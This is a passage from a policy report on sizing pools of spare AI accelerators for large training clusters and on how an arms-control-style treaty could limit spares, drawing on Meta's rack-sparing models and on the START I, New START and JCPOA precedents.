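Waiting is almost five times cheaper, and with one failure a year it would be almost 60 times cheaper. Meta paid for the buffer because a website has to stay online during a power failure, but a training job can stop and continue the next day. So power and cooling failures are a poor reason to keep a large pool of spare accelerators. Spares wouldn't help at all in some outages. None of Delta's eight system-wide outages in the period that Cui and colleagues studied resulted from a GPU error. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply.

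Losing a smaller group of servers at once is more realistic. Wan and colleagues tested how ByteRobust recovers from a switch failure that removes 32 machines at once, and assigned that failure a probability of 1 percent. Their largest job has four standbys, so ByteRobust would have to find the other 28 machines elsewhere. It would also run short when it removes a whole group of suspect servers, because one group of eight is twice the number of standbys.

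Group removals also make the number of absent servers less predictable. In ByteDance's mixture-of-experts job, if each group removal took eight servers and all eight came back together, the standard deviation would be about twice the Poisson value. For 12,500 servers with the high inputs, that would raise the spare pool from 542 to about 600. The true effect should be smaller, because the healthy servers in a group need only testing and can return sooner.

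A period of frequent failures matters more than these sudden groups. On Meta's RSC-1 research cluster, the 30-day failure rate peaked at 2.7 times the average. If removals rose in the same proportion, a cluster of 12,500 servers with the central inputs would have 218 servers out of service instead of 81. It would need about 250 spares, or 2 percent, which is the bottom of the range that Nanos and colleagues report. An operator could therefore keep 2 percent of its servers as spares to prepare for its worst month, with no intention of hiding computing power. However, many driver and firmware faults need only an update, and they can also affect the spares, which normally run the same software.

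A defective batch of chips has a similar effect but lasts longer. In the earlier example, 10,000 of an owner's 100,000 accelerators had a defect that destroyed a fifth of those 10,000 within a year, which adds about 5.5 failures a day. If each failure keeps a server out for 21 days while a GPU goes back to the manufacturer, the defect adds 115 servers to the 81 usually out, and the owner would need a pool of 229 spares instead of 103. Loose GPUs in storage would shorten the repairs if they came from a different batch.

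## Adjusting the pool for rack-scale systems and failure-tolerant software

In a rack-scale system, one broken tray can keep 72 GPUs out of a training job, so the owner needs a much larger share of spares than with eight-GPU servers. With the central inputs from the previous sections, 1.8 removals per 1,000 servers per day and 3.6 days of repair, a cluster of 18,432 GPUs built from 2,304 servers needs 25 spare servers, or 1.1 percent, to cover absences 99 percent of the time. The same cluster built from 256 racks needs 23 spare racks, or 9 percent. This assumes that faults are as common per GPU in both designs and that a faulty rack is out for as long as a server would be.

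### Why the other GPUs have to wait

Training software usually divides the work in several ways at once, as *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes. The job trains several copies of the model, called replicas, on different parts of the data. Within a replica, different groups of GPUs hold different layers. Within each group, tensor parallelism splits every layer across all the GPUs, which must combine their results at each layer. This works well only over very fast links, so engineers usually keep each group within one set of GPUs connected by NVLink.

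Larger groups are faster. For a 480-billion-parameter model on about 32,000 GPUs, Arfeen and colleagues put GPU utilization at 87 percent with 32 GPUs per NVLink connection and 68 percent with eight. But a group that is missing a GPU can't borrow one from the next rack, because the link between racks is too slow. If 0.1 percent of GPUs are broken at random places in the cluster, the share of complete groups is:

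0.999^8 = 99.2 percent, with eight GPUs to a group

0.999^64 = 93.8 percent, with 64 GPUs to a group

The GPUs in a rack also share parts. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes a GB300 rack with nine switch trays that hold 18 switch chips in total, and every GPU has one link to each chip. A fault in a switch tray therefore affects all 72 GPUs.

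### Meta's calculation for spare racks

Meta has published its own method for sizing such a pool. Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026), in *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, model a cluster of four zones, each with 256 racks of 72 GPUs. A "rack" here is a 72-GPU unit that Meta spreads over two physical racks, joined by cables, with 18 trays in each (Arnold and Bowman, 2025). Each unit therefore has 36 trays of two GPUs, whereas NVIDIA's standard rack has 18 trays of four.

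The model assumes one fault per 20,000 hours for each tray, one per 10,000 hours for the parts that a whole rack shares, and 24 hours for a repair. Any of these faults makes the rack unusable for the job:

36 ÷ 20,000 + 1 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0019 faults per rack per hour, or one every 526 hours

24 ÷ (526 + 24) = 4.4 percent of racks down, on average

256 × 4.4% = 11.2 racks

With a binomial distribution, 22 is the smallest number of spares that is enough 99.9 percent of the time. That is 8.6 percent of the 256 racks, the same share that Quirk and colleagues report. As with ordinary servers, the 22 include the racks in repair, so on an average day about 11 are in repair and 11 are ready.

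At any moment, only 0.12 percent of the trays have a fault, but because each rack holds 36 trays, more than 4 percent of the racks are incomplete.

Keeping a separate pool in each of the four zones takes 88 spare racks in total, while a single pool for all 1,024 racks would need about 66, or 6.4 percent. Meta's spares have to be in the same building as the racks they replace.

The assumed fault rate is high compared with records from older clusters. It equals 5.1 faults per 1,000 eight-GPU groups per day, almost three times the central removal rate. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a fault every 23 minutes, not far from the 18 minutes that Salpekar and colleagues give for that size. Quirk and colleagues present the inputs as production parameters but don't explain how Meta measured them. They checked the formulas against a simulation and found a difference of less than 1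 percent in effective training time. This is a good test of the mathematics, but not of the fault rates.

Repair time matters even more for racks than for servers. If each fault took 3.6 days to fix, 14 percent of the racks would be down on average and the zone would need about 54 spares, or 21 percent. Storing spare trays would shorten the wait, as storing single GPUs does for ordinary servers. If every rack were back within six hours, nine spare racks (3.5 percent) would be enough. The owner would also need about 61 trays in storage to cover 3.6-day tray repairs, which adds 0.7 percent. The total could therefore be about 4.2 percent, roughly half of Meta's 8.6 percent. This assumes that shared parts can be replaced just as quickly, which may be optimistic for cabling faults.

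### Spares inside each rack

Quirk and colleagues also consider planning the job for 64 GPUs per rack and leaving eight idle. If a tray fails, a spare tray in the same rack takes over. The rack goes out of service only if more than four of its 36 trays are broken at once, which almost never happens, or if a shared part fails. Failures of shared parts put 0.24 percent of racks out of service on average, so four spare racks are enough for a zone.

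The eight idle GPUs are 11.1 percent of each rack. The four spare racks add 1.4 percent, counting only the 64 GPUs in each that aren't already spares. The total is 12.5 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for spare racks alone.

The model can also split each rack into smaller blocks, so that a broken tray disables only 36 or 18 GPUs. The last column of this table gives the useful output of the 73,728-GPU cluster as the equivalent number of GPUs running without interruption at a baseline speed.

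| Layout | Spares inside blocks | Spare blocks | All spares | Useful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72-GPU blocks | 0% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 59,821 |
| 72-GPU blocks, 8 spare | 11.1% | 1.4% | 12.5% | 61,134 |
| 36-GPU blocks | 0% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 56,110 |
| 36-GPU blocks, 4 spare | 11.1% | 1.0% | 12.1% | 57,330 |
| 18-GPU blocks | 0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 49,912 |
| 18-GPU blocks, 2 spare | 11.1% | 0.9% | 12.0% | 50,307 |

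The layout with the most idle chips has the highest output because each rack has a fixed power budget. The power that eight idle GPUs don't use can go to the other 64, which then run 3.4 percent faster. With this extra power, the cluster produces about 2 percent more than it would with spare racks alone. Without it, the cluster would produce about 1 percent less than with spare racks alone.

An owner using this layout could honestly call it the best design and say it needs 12.5 percent of its GPUs as spares, even though failures alone justify only 8.6 percent under the same assumptions. The other 2,880 GPUs are idle because the owner gains slightly more from their electricity than from their computing.

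Smaller blocks need far fewer spares but slow training, because fewer GPUs can work together over fast links. With 18-GPU blocks, spares fall to 2.6 percent and output falls by 17 percent. Stranded blocks can also cancel the saving in spares. Some groups of blocks have to stay together in one zone, so the number of working blocks must be a multiple of the group size, and any left over are stranded. Quirk and colleagues note that halving the block size roughly halves the spare blocks but can strand just as many.

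No layout is best for every cluster. In most of the cases that Quirk and colleagues examined, 36-GPU blocks gave the highest share of GPU time spent on useful work. Blocks of 72 were best once the model included the speed gained from larger groups.

### Evidence from racks in use

Meta appears to be running something close to its preferred layout. In October 2026, ServerNews reported, citing The Register and information from Meta, that more than 11 percent of the accelerators in the company's Prometheus cluster in Ohio had failed or were idle, waiting for another chip to fail (*Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов*). That is close to the 11.1 percent that eight GPUs out of 72 would represent. In *Inside Prometheus*, Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) credit the gigawatt-scale cluster with making Meta's Muse models possible.

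The reported 11 percent share doesn't separate failed chips from idle ones. If the sparing model's fault rates and 24-hour repairs applied, about 0.4 percent of all GPUs would be broken or stuck in a broken rack on an average day, and nearly all of the 11 percent would be working chips.

Actual failure rates for the newest racks are harder to find. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that nobody had yet completed a large training run on NVIDIA's GB200 racks. The copper connections at the back of the rack were still unreliable after extensive testing, and operators complained that the diagnostic tools for them were poor. That account is now out of date. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, a 2026 post on benchmark results, reports training on 8,192 GPUs in both GB200 and GB300 racks. It also describes chips that route around some of their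 own faults, but gives no failure rates. The benchmark runs are too short to measure them. One lasted 7 minutes, and at the fault rates in Meta's model, a cluster of that size would have a fault only about every four and a half hours.

Failure rates may fall with experience, as they did on Meta's earlier clusters. Zhang and colleagues report that the training-failure rate of Meta's AMD MI350X GPUs has more than halved from its peak and is approaching that of its NVIDIA GPUs. An allowance based on a rack's first year could therefore be too large a year later.

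The size of the unit isn't changing yet. NVIDIA's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also links 72 GPUs, according to Rojas (2026), in *A new Nvidia chip rack beat six of seven industry benchmarks*. Like Meta, SkyPilot, a company that sells scheduling software, suggests that operators leave part of each rack unused. It says in an October 2026 post, *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler*, that using fewer of a rack's servers makes the rack significantly more reliable.

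### Training with incomplete racks

An owner could also change the software so that an incomplete rack can keep working. Arfeen and colleagues, who include several NVIDIA engineers, propose a method called nonuniform tensor parallelism. Normally every group of GPUs splits a layer in the same way, so each GPU exchanges updates with the GPU that holds the same piece in another replica. If one group has only 30 working GPUs and the others have 32, the pieces no longer match. The software rearranges the updates inside the healthy groups before the exchange and restores the original arrangement afterwards. Most of this happens while the GPUs are still computing, so it adds little time.

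A group with fewer GPUs is still slower, and the others would have to wait for it. One solution is to give its replica less data. In the simulations, a replica whose groups run on 30 GPUs handles seven samples at a time instead of eight. The software also places incomplete groups in the same replica where possible, so that they slow down fewer healthy groups. The other solution is to give the remaining GPUs more power. A group missing two GPUs needs about 15 percent more power per GPU to keep up, and one missing four needs 30 percent more.

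Arfeen and colleagues simulated about 32,000 GPUs in groups of 32, using the Llama 3 failure rate and a five-day recovery from hardware failures. They found how many spare groups would let the job continue without pausing or reducing the amount of data per step.

| Method | Spare 32-GPU groups | Share of cluster | Largest loss of throughput without spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop any replica that has a failed GPU | 90 | about 9% | 12% |
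| Uneven tensor parallelism | 16 | about 1.6% | 3% |
| Uneven tensor parallelism with extra power | 0 | 0% | under 1% |

The paper calls these groups racks in one place, but each is less than half the size of a 72-GPU rack. The same failures require 2,880 spare GPUs, 512, or none, depending on the method.

The result with no spares should be treated as a possibility rather than a standard. It depends on racks that can supply and cool GPUs at up to 30 percent above their normal power. The working prototype ran on only 16 A100 GPUs in two ordinary servers, and the results for larger groups come from a simulator. The middle row still shows that the number of spares an owner needs depends partly on the choice of software.

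### Faster recovery

Two other methods reduce the time a job loses to failures, but have less effect on the number of spares.

Salpekar and colleagues divide Meta's training job into replicas that can fail independently, each with thousands of GPUs in a single building. When a GPU fails, the software restarts only its replica while the others continue. The restarted replica copies the current state of the model from the GPUs of a healthy replica. During that training step, it contributes an update of zero, then receives the same combined update as the others, so all the replicas match again.

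In tests with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the pause after a failure from 10 minutes to 3, enough to raise effective training time from the 44 percent calculated earlier to 80 percent. Much of the time is saved by not reconnecting the entire cluster, which takes about 200 seconds at that size, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs. The amount of data per step varies when a replica is missing, which could affect the quality of the model. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant harm to the final result in experiments on 256 GPUs, and they extrapolate from these to the full cluster.

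With failure-tolerant software, broken servers still need replacing, but a shortage of spares holds up fewer servers. In a cluster of 12,500 ordinary servers with 25 independent replicas, a missing server would hold up only the 500 in its own replica. With the central inputs, and if a spare is worth keeping only when it saves more server time than it ties up, the best pool falls from 114 spares to 103. That is only about a tenth fewer, even though the software gives the owner far more training time.

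TrainMover, a system Lao and colleagues built at Alibaba, shortens the interruption when a hot spare replaces a failed server. Ordinarily, the replacement has to load its software, connect to the other servers and warm up while the whole job waits. TrainMover prepares a standby server in advance by running practice training steps on it, using recorded data in place of messages from other servers. The standby can replace any server that fails. On 1,024 GPUs, an unexpected failure stopped training for less than 30 seconds, compared with nearly 300 for a normal restart.

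Lao and colleagues estimate that, in a job on 32,000 GPUs, one standby that cuts recovery from 4.45 minutes to 20 seconds is worth about as much as 2,400 additional GPUs. This weakens the case for the extra 10 to 20 percent of hardware that Google Cloud says companies can end up buying. The pool still needs more than one prepared standby, because something has to replace it after each failure. The standby would also need to fit the rack design, so if a job uses all 72 GPUs in a rack as one group, the standby has to be another complete rack.

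### Google's TPU pods

When a TPU fails in one of Google's clusters, Google moves the job off the affected rack and onto another one, according to *Morphlux* (2025). Optical circuit switches, which redirect light from one fiber to another, then connect the new set of racks directly, so the replacement rack doesn't have to be next to the others.

This makes spares easier to share, since one rack can replace any other on the same switches, but one bad chip still displaces a whole rack. *Morphlux* warns that a free set of servers may not be available for every job that loses a chip. Lao and colleagues report that Google keeps standby units, called cubes, in each of its large TPU clusters for maintenance and recovery, and that Alibaba reserves 6 percent of the GPUs in each segment of its training network as backup.

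### Consequences for a spares allowance

A single percentage would not suit all hardware. Spares of about 1 percent would be enough for a large cluster of eight-GPU servers but would leave an owner of 72-GPU racks short of spares almost all the time. An allowance of 12.5 percent would cover Meta's preferred layout but give the owner of ordinary servers more than ten times what it needs. Negotiators would need to know how many accelerators one fault disables, which depends on the rack and on how the training job uses it.

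Most spares for these racks are installed and powered, so a treaty couldn't confine them to storage sites. In Meta's 73,728-GPU example, the preferred layout has 9,216 spare GPUs, of which about 8,950 would be in working order on an average day. That is more than half the number of GPUs used to train Llama 3 405B, and the spares are newer and faster GPUs. Negotiators would need to decide separately whether such spares should count as deployed.

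The power budget limits what an owner could gain by secretly using a rack's eight spare GPUs. If all 72 GPUs ran at normal speed, the other 64 would lose their 3.4 percent boost, so the rack would do about 9 percent more computing instead of 12.5 percent. This limit doesn't apply to spare racks with their own power supply. A rack missing one two-GPU tray can also still run smaller jobs on its other 70 GPUs.

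A treaty could set a lower spare allowance and leave owners to adapt. Under Meta's assumptions, switching from spares inside racks to spare racks would cut the spare share from 12.5 to 8.6 percent and reduce output by about 2 percent. Splitting racks into 36-GPU blocks would cut the share to 4.7 percent and reduce output by about 8 percent. Uneven tensor parallelism could probably achieve a similar cut in spares with less lost output, but negotiators shouldn't rely on it until someone has shown that it works on full-size racks.

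## How earlier arms agreements limited spares

Missiles and uranium centrifuges also break down, so governments that agreed to limit them had to decide how many spares to allow. START I, a 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, set separate limits on spare mobile missiles and spare mobile launchers. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited spare launchers but not spare missiles. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), tied the supply of spare centrifuges to how often centrifuges failed, which makes it the closest precedent for AI chips.

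### START I: ceilings on spare mobile missiles

START I's main ceilings covered deployed weapons, one of which limited each side to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. A deployed missile was one in an operational launcher, which could be an underground silo, a truck, a railcar or a submarine tube. The US Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* lists separate limits on items outside that total.

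| Item | Limit for each side |
|---|---|
| Spare missiles for mobile launchers | 250, of which at most 125 for rail launchers |
| Non-deployed mobile launchers | 110, of which at most 18 on rail |
| Spare mobile missiles at one base | Two of each type |
| Spare mobile launchers at one base | Two of each type |
| Storage and repair sites for missiles | 50 |
| Missile submarines in dry dock near one base | Two |

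The limit of 250 spare missiles was generous. START I allowed each side 1,100 warheads on deployed mobile missiles. If each missile carried one warhead, 250 spares would equal 23 percent of the largest permitted force. The share would be higher if each missile carried several warheads, because the force would be smaller. The allowance of 110 launchers was tighter because it included launchers for training and tests.

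A US government analysis, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* (available from FAS), gives two reasons for such limits. They made it harder to reload launchers quickly, and they kept either side from adding uncounted missiles and launchers to its deployed force. Mobile systems were the bigger worry on both counts. A spare missile and a spare truck-mounted launcher together make another usable weapon that a crew can drive away, whereas a new silo is hard to hide, and START I counted one no later than 12 months after digging began. According to the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2021), the key advantage of mobile missiles is that they can be hidden, although satellites can see them. The second part of the US analysis, *START I*, confirms that spare missiles of other kinds had no overall limit.

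Storage sites for spare missiles generally had to be at least 100 kilometers from launchers of the same type. A similar rule would do little to limit spare AI chips. Hot spares can't be kept at a distance, and a truck can carry cold spares 100 kilometers in an afternoon. A delay of a few hours matters in a nuclear war, but it matters much less in a long training run. The Llama 3 record alone covers 54 days of training.

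START I's limit of two submarines in dry dock per base is a more useful precedent for a chip agreement. Inspectors could not check the warheads of a submarine in dry dock, so without the limit a side could have avoided inspections by keeping many submarines there. A chip agreement that exempted machines in repair from some checks would need a similar limit.

The rule for counting missiles in maintenance could also work for servers. A missile removed from its launcher still counted as deployed if it stayed at the base and no other missile had replaced it. Neither side could lower its deployed total by sending missiles to the workshop, and no missile counted twice. A server could count as working until a spare replaced it, then move to the category for spares and repairs.

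### New START: a limit on launchers but not on missiles

New START's three main limits allowed each side up to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers in total, deployed or not (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *New START Treaty*). A side with 700 deployed systems could therefore have another 100 launchers and bombers, or 12.5 percent of the total. These included empty launchers, test launchers and bombers in repair.

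That happens to match the percentage of spares in Meta's preferred rack layout, but failure rates were not the stated reason for it. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* says the 800 limit was meant to restrict each side's ability to "break out" of the treaty by quickly deploying stored systems.

New START set no limit on the number of missiles outside launchers. The US analysis explains why the treaty capped launchers, but its account of the main limits gives no reason for leaving out stored missiles. American officials evidently knew of the gap, because START I had already left most spare missiles without an overall ceiling, and the US analysis says that later talks should cover stored nuclear weapons. Ford's suggestion in *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* (2010) that nobody had thought to address stored missiles therefore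 seems unlikely. The negotiators probably considered a missile of little use without a launcher. They had also set out to make verification simpler and cheaper than under START I, and counting every stored missile against a limit would have made it harder.

Ford's main criticism was about mobile missiles. Spare missiles add little to a force of silos, because the silos are in known places and would be difficult to reload in a war. A mobile launcher is harder to find, and the parties to earlier agreements had understood that a crew might reload one in less than four hours. Ford also noticed that New START defined a mobile launcher as including a self-propelled vehicle, so a launcher on a railcar, which a locomotive has to pull, might fall outside the limits. Ford acknowledged that this reading could be wrong. A chip agreement could easily have the same kind of gap. If it defined the limited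 item as a complete server, loose GPUs in a storeroom would not count.

New START treated maintenance differently from START I. When a crew removed a missile from its launcher for any reason, both became non-deployed, and the owner had to notify the other side within five days. This rule works for a few hundred large missiles, each with its own identification number. A cluster of 12,500 servers would have about 22 removals a day at the central rate, or more than 8,000 a year. Under the central assumptions about repair, nine in ten of the removed servers would be back within three days, before the notice was due. An agreement on chips would need either automatic reporting or a rule that covered only longer absences.

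New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep the limits, but the United States declined and said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that the two countries still had no nuclear arms control treaty in force in late September. The Russian proposal had still not been implemented in November, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START Not Implemented* (2026).

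### The Iran agreement: spares linked to breakage

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it at high speed, and some machines break in normal use. Annex I of the JCPOA (attached to UN Security Council Resolution 2231, 2015) allowed Iran to enrich uranium at Natanz with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model, the IR-1. Iran could keep another 1,044 at Fordow but agreed not to enrich uranium there. It had to store its excess machines at Natanz, under continuous monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

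Iran could take IR-1s out of storage only to replace failed or damaged ones, one for one. The IAEA had to confirm that a machine had failed before Iran removed it. For ten years, Iran could make new IR-1s only if the stock in storage fell to 500 or below. It could then produce them "at a rate up to the average monthly crash rate", as long as the stock did not exceed 500.

The threshold of 500 is 9.9 percent of the 5,060 machines at Natanz and 8.2 percent of all 6,104. If a tenth of the Natanz machines broke each year, 500 spares would last about a year.

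But Iran started with far more than 500 spares. It had nearly 18,500 IR-1s before the agreement, according to *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a guide to its terms:

18,500 − 6,104 = about 12,400 IR-1s in storage

(12,400 − 500) ÷ 10 = 1,190 failures a year to reach the threshold in ten years

1,190 ÷ 6,104 = 19 percent of installed machines a year

Iran therefore had two spares for every installed machine. If all the spares worked, about a fifth of the installed machines would have had to fail every year before Iran could make any more. Some of the spares may not have worked, since only about 9,900 of the original 18,500 machines were enriching uranium.

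The stock seems to have stayed well above the threshold. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the IAEA certified the removal of more than 13,000 centrifuges, which fits the estimate above if it includes the 1,000 or so newer machines at Natanz. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* concludes that neither normal breakage nor sabotage at Natanz in April 2021 substantially reduced the total number of IR-1s. That conclusion covers the whole inventory, so it doesn't show how many machines Iran replaced. The rule also operated only briefly under normal conditions, because the United States left the agreement in 2018 and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year.

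When an agreement allows new production to replace broken machines, the owner has a reason to report more breakage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran's Compliance with the JCPOA Nuclear Limits* warned that Iran could cite the frequent breakage of its newer IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges to justify making many more rotor assemblies, the spinning parts. For the IR-1, the JCPOA limited this risk by requiring outside confirmation of each failure and capping the stock that Iran could refill with new production.

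The basic method suits accelerators well, since the owner gets a replacement only for a confirmed loss. But the percentage is too high for accelerators in ordinary servers. For an owner of 100,000, 9.9 percent would be 9,900 spares, 12 times the central estimate of 824.

Negotiators would also have to define carefully what counts as a "crash". At the central rate, removals from the 12,500-server cluster would take about 66,000 accelerators out of service each year, but only about 1,000 would be lost permanently. If the agreement allowed a new server for every removal, the owner could replace two-thirds of the cluster each year and keep the repaired machines.

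Accelerators are also harder than centrifuges to replace with an identical model. Iran made its own centrifuges, and the JCPOA limited production to the agreement's requirements. Accelerator owners mostly buy from companies that serve thousands of other customers and release new models every year or two. If a rule required replacements to be the same type, an owner could be left without any once production ended. A rule that counted chips regardless of type would let the owner upgrade through repairs. Measuring replacements in H100-equivalents would prevent such upgrades.

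The JCPOA also limited Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, so hidden spare centrifuges would have produced material that Iran also had to hide. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy or delete, so an inspector of computing clusters has no comparable stockpile to weigh.

### What limits the use of a spare chip

One could object that the missile treaties are a poor argument for strict limits on spare chips. Governments accepted large or unlimited missile stocks because launchers were the bottleneck, and a similar bottleneck might make spare chips harmless.

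The treaties partly support this objection. New START capped launchers but not spare missiles. At silo bases, START I let each side keep either two spare missiles and six sets of loading equipment or four spare missiles and two sets, since a quick reload requires both missiles and equipment. But START I did cap spare missiles for mobile launchers, where the bottleneck was weaker. The JCPOA controlled the bottleneck directly by requiring Iran to store pipework, vacuum pumps and the electrical equipment that drives centrifuges, along with its excess centrifuges.

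| Spare | What it needs before use | Limit on that equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Silo missile under START I | Silo and loading equipment | Yes, on both |
| Mobile missile under New START | Mobile launcher | Yes, within the total of 800 |
| Centrifuge under the JCPOA | Pipework and electrical drives | Yes, excess equipment in monitored storage |
| Loose accelerator | Server, power and network | An agreement would have to add one |
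| Cold spare server | Power and network | An agreement would have to add one |
| Hot spare server | A change in the scheduler | No missing equipment to limit |

Power is the bottleneck most like a launcher, because power capacity takes a long time to build and is hard to hide in large amounts. It would restrict a large reserve in one place. If an eight-GPU server needs 10 kilowatts, a reserve of 50,000 accelerators, or 5 percent of a stock of one million, would need about 63 megawatts before cooling. The same reserve would be much less noticeable if it were spread over many declared data centers. A cluster of 12,500 servers with a 5 percent allowance would have 625 extra servers. If 81 of the cluster's servers were in repair on an average day, the remaining 544 extras would add 5.4 megawatts to the 125 the cluster already uses. Some of that power would already be available if the owner had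 built the site to run its hot spares.

Training a large model on thousands of hidden accelerators would require fast links between them. Without those links, the accelerators could still run single-GPU jobs, which were common on Meta's RSC-1 cluster. An owner could also use scattered spares to run finished models or small experiments, leaving more of the declared cluster free for large training runs.

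Server assembly is an obstacle only for loose chips. An empty server contains no accelerators, so it would not count under a chip cap, and an owner could stock empty servers alongside loose GPUs and install the GPUs later. To make assembly a bottleneck, an agreement would have to cover empty servers too, much as the JCPOA covered pipework.

The launcher argument therefore supports a looser limit on cold spares than on hot spares, provided that the owner has no unused servers, power and network connections for the cold ones. Hot spares already have all three, so they are more like missiles in launchers than missiles in storage.

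## Setting a treaty limit on spares and units in repair

In a large cluster of ordinary servers, failures justify keeping about 1 percent more accelerators than the jobs use. In a country with 5 million accelerators, 1 percent is 50,000, more than enough for a large training run. Anyone drafting a limit therefore needs to work out both how many extra machines the failure rates and repair times justify and what those machines could compute if their owners switched them all on. The difference between the number justified and the number that would be safe depends partly on which machines the limit covers.

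### What existing proposals provide

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sort the policies of eight proposed AI agreements into categories. Seven of the proposals include a registry of chip locations, six would track chip production, and two would cap production. None of the categories concerns spares, repairs or stored chips, but the categories are broad, so one of the eight texts may still mention them.

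The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is one of the eight and has the most relevant rules. Besides counting broken chips as functional, it would let an executive council limit annual chip production. The limit would leave room for replacing aging chips and for modest growth, but not for stockpiling. This covers newly made replacements, but neither the article on production nor the one on moving chips into monitored sites gives a number for spares that owners already hold.

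A newer proposal would regulate how companies use their chips instead of how many they have. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every GPU-hour and publish the share that goes to each purpose, perhaps every two weeks. Hot spares, downtime and new racks that haven't started work would all count as idle compute, so a reader couldn't distinguish broken machines from working ones that the company is holding back. Idle compute makes up 7 percent of the total in their illustrative example. Dean and Larsen think that thorough auditing could limit the error in such disclosures to about 6 percent. That is several times the share of spares that a large server cluster needs, so a company could hide its whole spare pool within the error.

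### Which machines the limit should cover

The same server can be a hot spare, a unit in repair and a cold spare within a month, so separate ceilings would each have to cover the peak number in that category. For example, a cluster of 12,500 servers might have 103 extra, the number justified by the central failure rate and repair time. On an average day, 81 of the extras are in repair and 22 are ready, but the number in repair can vary from about 60 to 103, leaving between 43 and zero ready spares. Separate ceilings would have to allow 103 servers in repair and 43 spares, or 146 in total, while a joint ceiling of 103 would meet the same need.

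The treaty could count hot spares as deployed. Inspectors would then not need to find out whether an installed server is a spare. The owner in the example would have to plan its training job for about 43 fewer servers, a loss of 0.3 percent.

Counting hot spares as deployed would matter more for rack-scale systems, whose owners may leave several GPUs idle in every rack. Meta's preferred layout has 9,216 spare GPUs in a cluster of 73,728, and an exemption for hot spares would exclude all 9,216 from the overall limit. Meta could keep this layout even if every GPU counted toward the limit, because the layout has the highest output for a fixed total number of GPUs.

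A treaty could count an accelerator as deployed as long as it sits in a connected server or rack, whether or not it works. Once a technician removes the accelerator or its whole server, it would count as non-deployed and fall under the sub-limit until someone reinstalls it or an inspector certifies its destruction. Loose GPUs, spare trays and boxed servers would also fall under the sub-limit.

This rule would keep short software repairs out of the sub-limit, because a server running automated tests stays where it is. In the central estimate, manual repairs and returns to the manufacturer account for 3.0 of the 3.6 days of average repair time. The 12,500-server cluster would then need a sub-limit of about 87 servers, or 0.7 percent. At Meta's fault rates, spare trays for a cluster of 72-GPU racks also come to about 0.7 percent. The working GPUs in an incomplete rack would still count as deployed.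 A single sub-limit could therefore suit both designs.

Drafters could also raise the overall ceiling by 1 percent instead of setting a sub-limit. Owners could use the extra machines however they liked, and inspectors would have less to check. This would be a reasonable trade for ordinary servers. For racks, the increase would have to be close to 9 percent to make up for every idle GPU, and the owners of ordinary servers would presumably ask for the same increase.

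### The share that failures justify

If an agreement also exempts installed spares, the test of need gives a much wider range of shares, which cover all extra accelerators, including those in repair.

| Cluster and conditions | Extra accelerators justified |
|---|---|
| 12,500 servers, central failure rate and repair time | 0.8% |
| The same, in a month with 2.7 times as many removals | 2.0% |
| The same, with no access to the manufacturer | 2.2% |
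| 12,500 servers, high failure rate and repair time | 4.3% |
| 256 racks, with spare trays in storage for quick repairs | 4.2% |
| 256 racks, without stored trays | 8.6% |

An owner can document its need without agreeing with inspectors on a failure rate, by adding up the days each server was out of service over a year and dividing by 365. For the first row of the table, the records should total about 29,600 server-days, or an average of 81 servers out of service at a time.

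If each owner's allowance were based on its own records, an owner that left broken servers on a shelf for a month would get a larger allowance. An agreement could avoid rewarding slow repairs by using other owners' records for the same server model instead. An owner with a special difficulty, such as export controls that cut it off from the manufacturer, could apply for more.

The figures for racks apply only to training jobs that need complete racks. An owner running finished models can lose a tray and continue with slightly less capacity. Suppose half of a country's accelerators are in racks. If all the racks are in large training jobs, the country needs about 4.7 percent extra. If half the racks are, and the rest need only spare trays, it needs about 2.7 percent. An owner asking for a rack-sized allowance should therefore have to show which racks it uses for large training jobs.

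The agreement could reduce the need for spares. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that 1,000 H100s would reach in about a month. Most of the remaining machines would be running existing models, and one of them could replace a failed machine in a small training job. Owners would still need an allowance for units in repair, but they would have little reason to keep dozens of complete racks in reserve.

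### What the pool could compute

Suppose that a country has 5 million H100-equivalents. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a training job achieves 40 percent of that. If 1 percent of the stock is spare:

5,000,000 × 1% = 50,000 accelerators

50,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 2 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^19) = 5 million seconds, or 58 days

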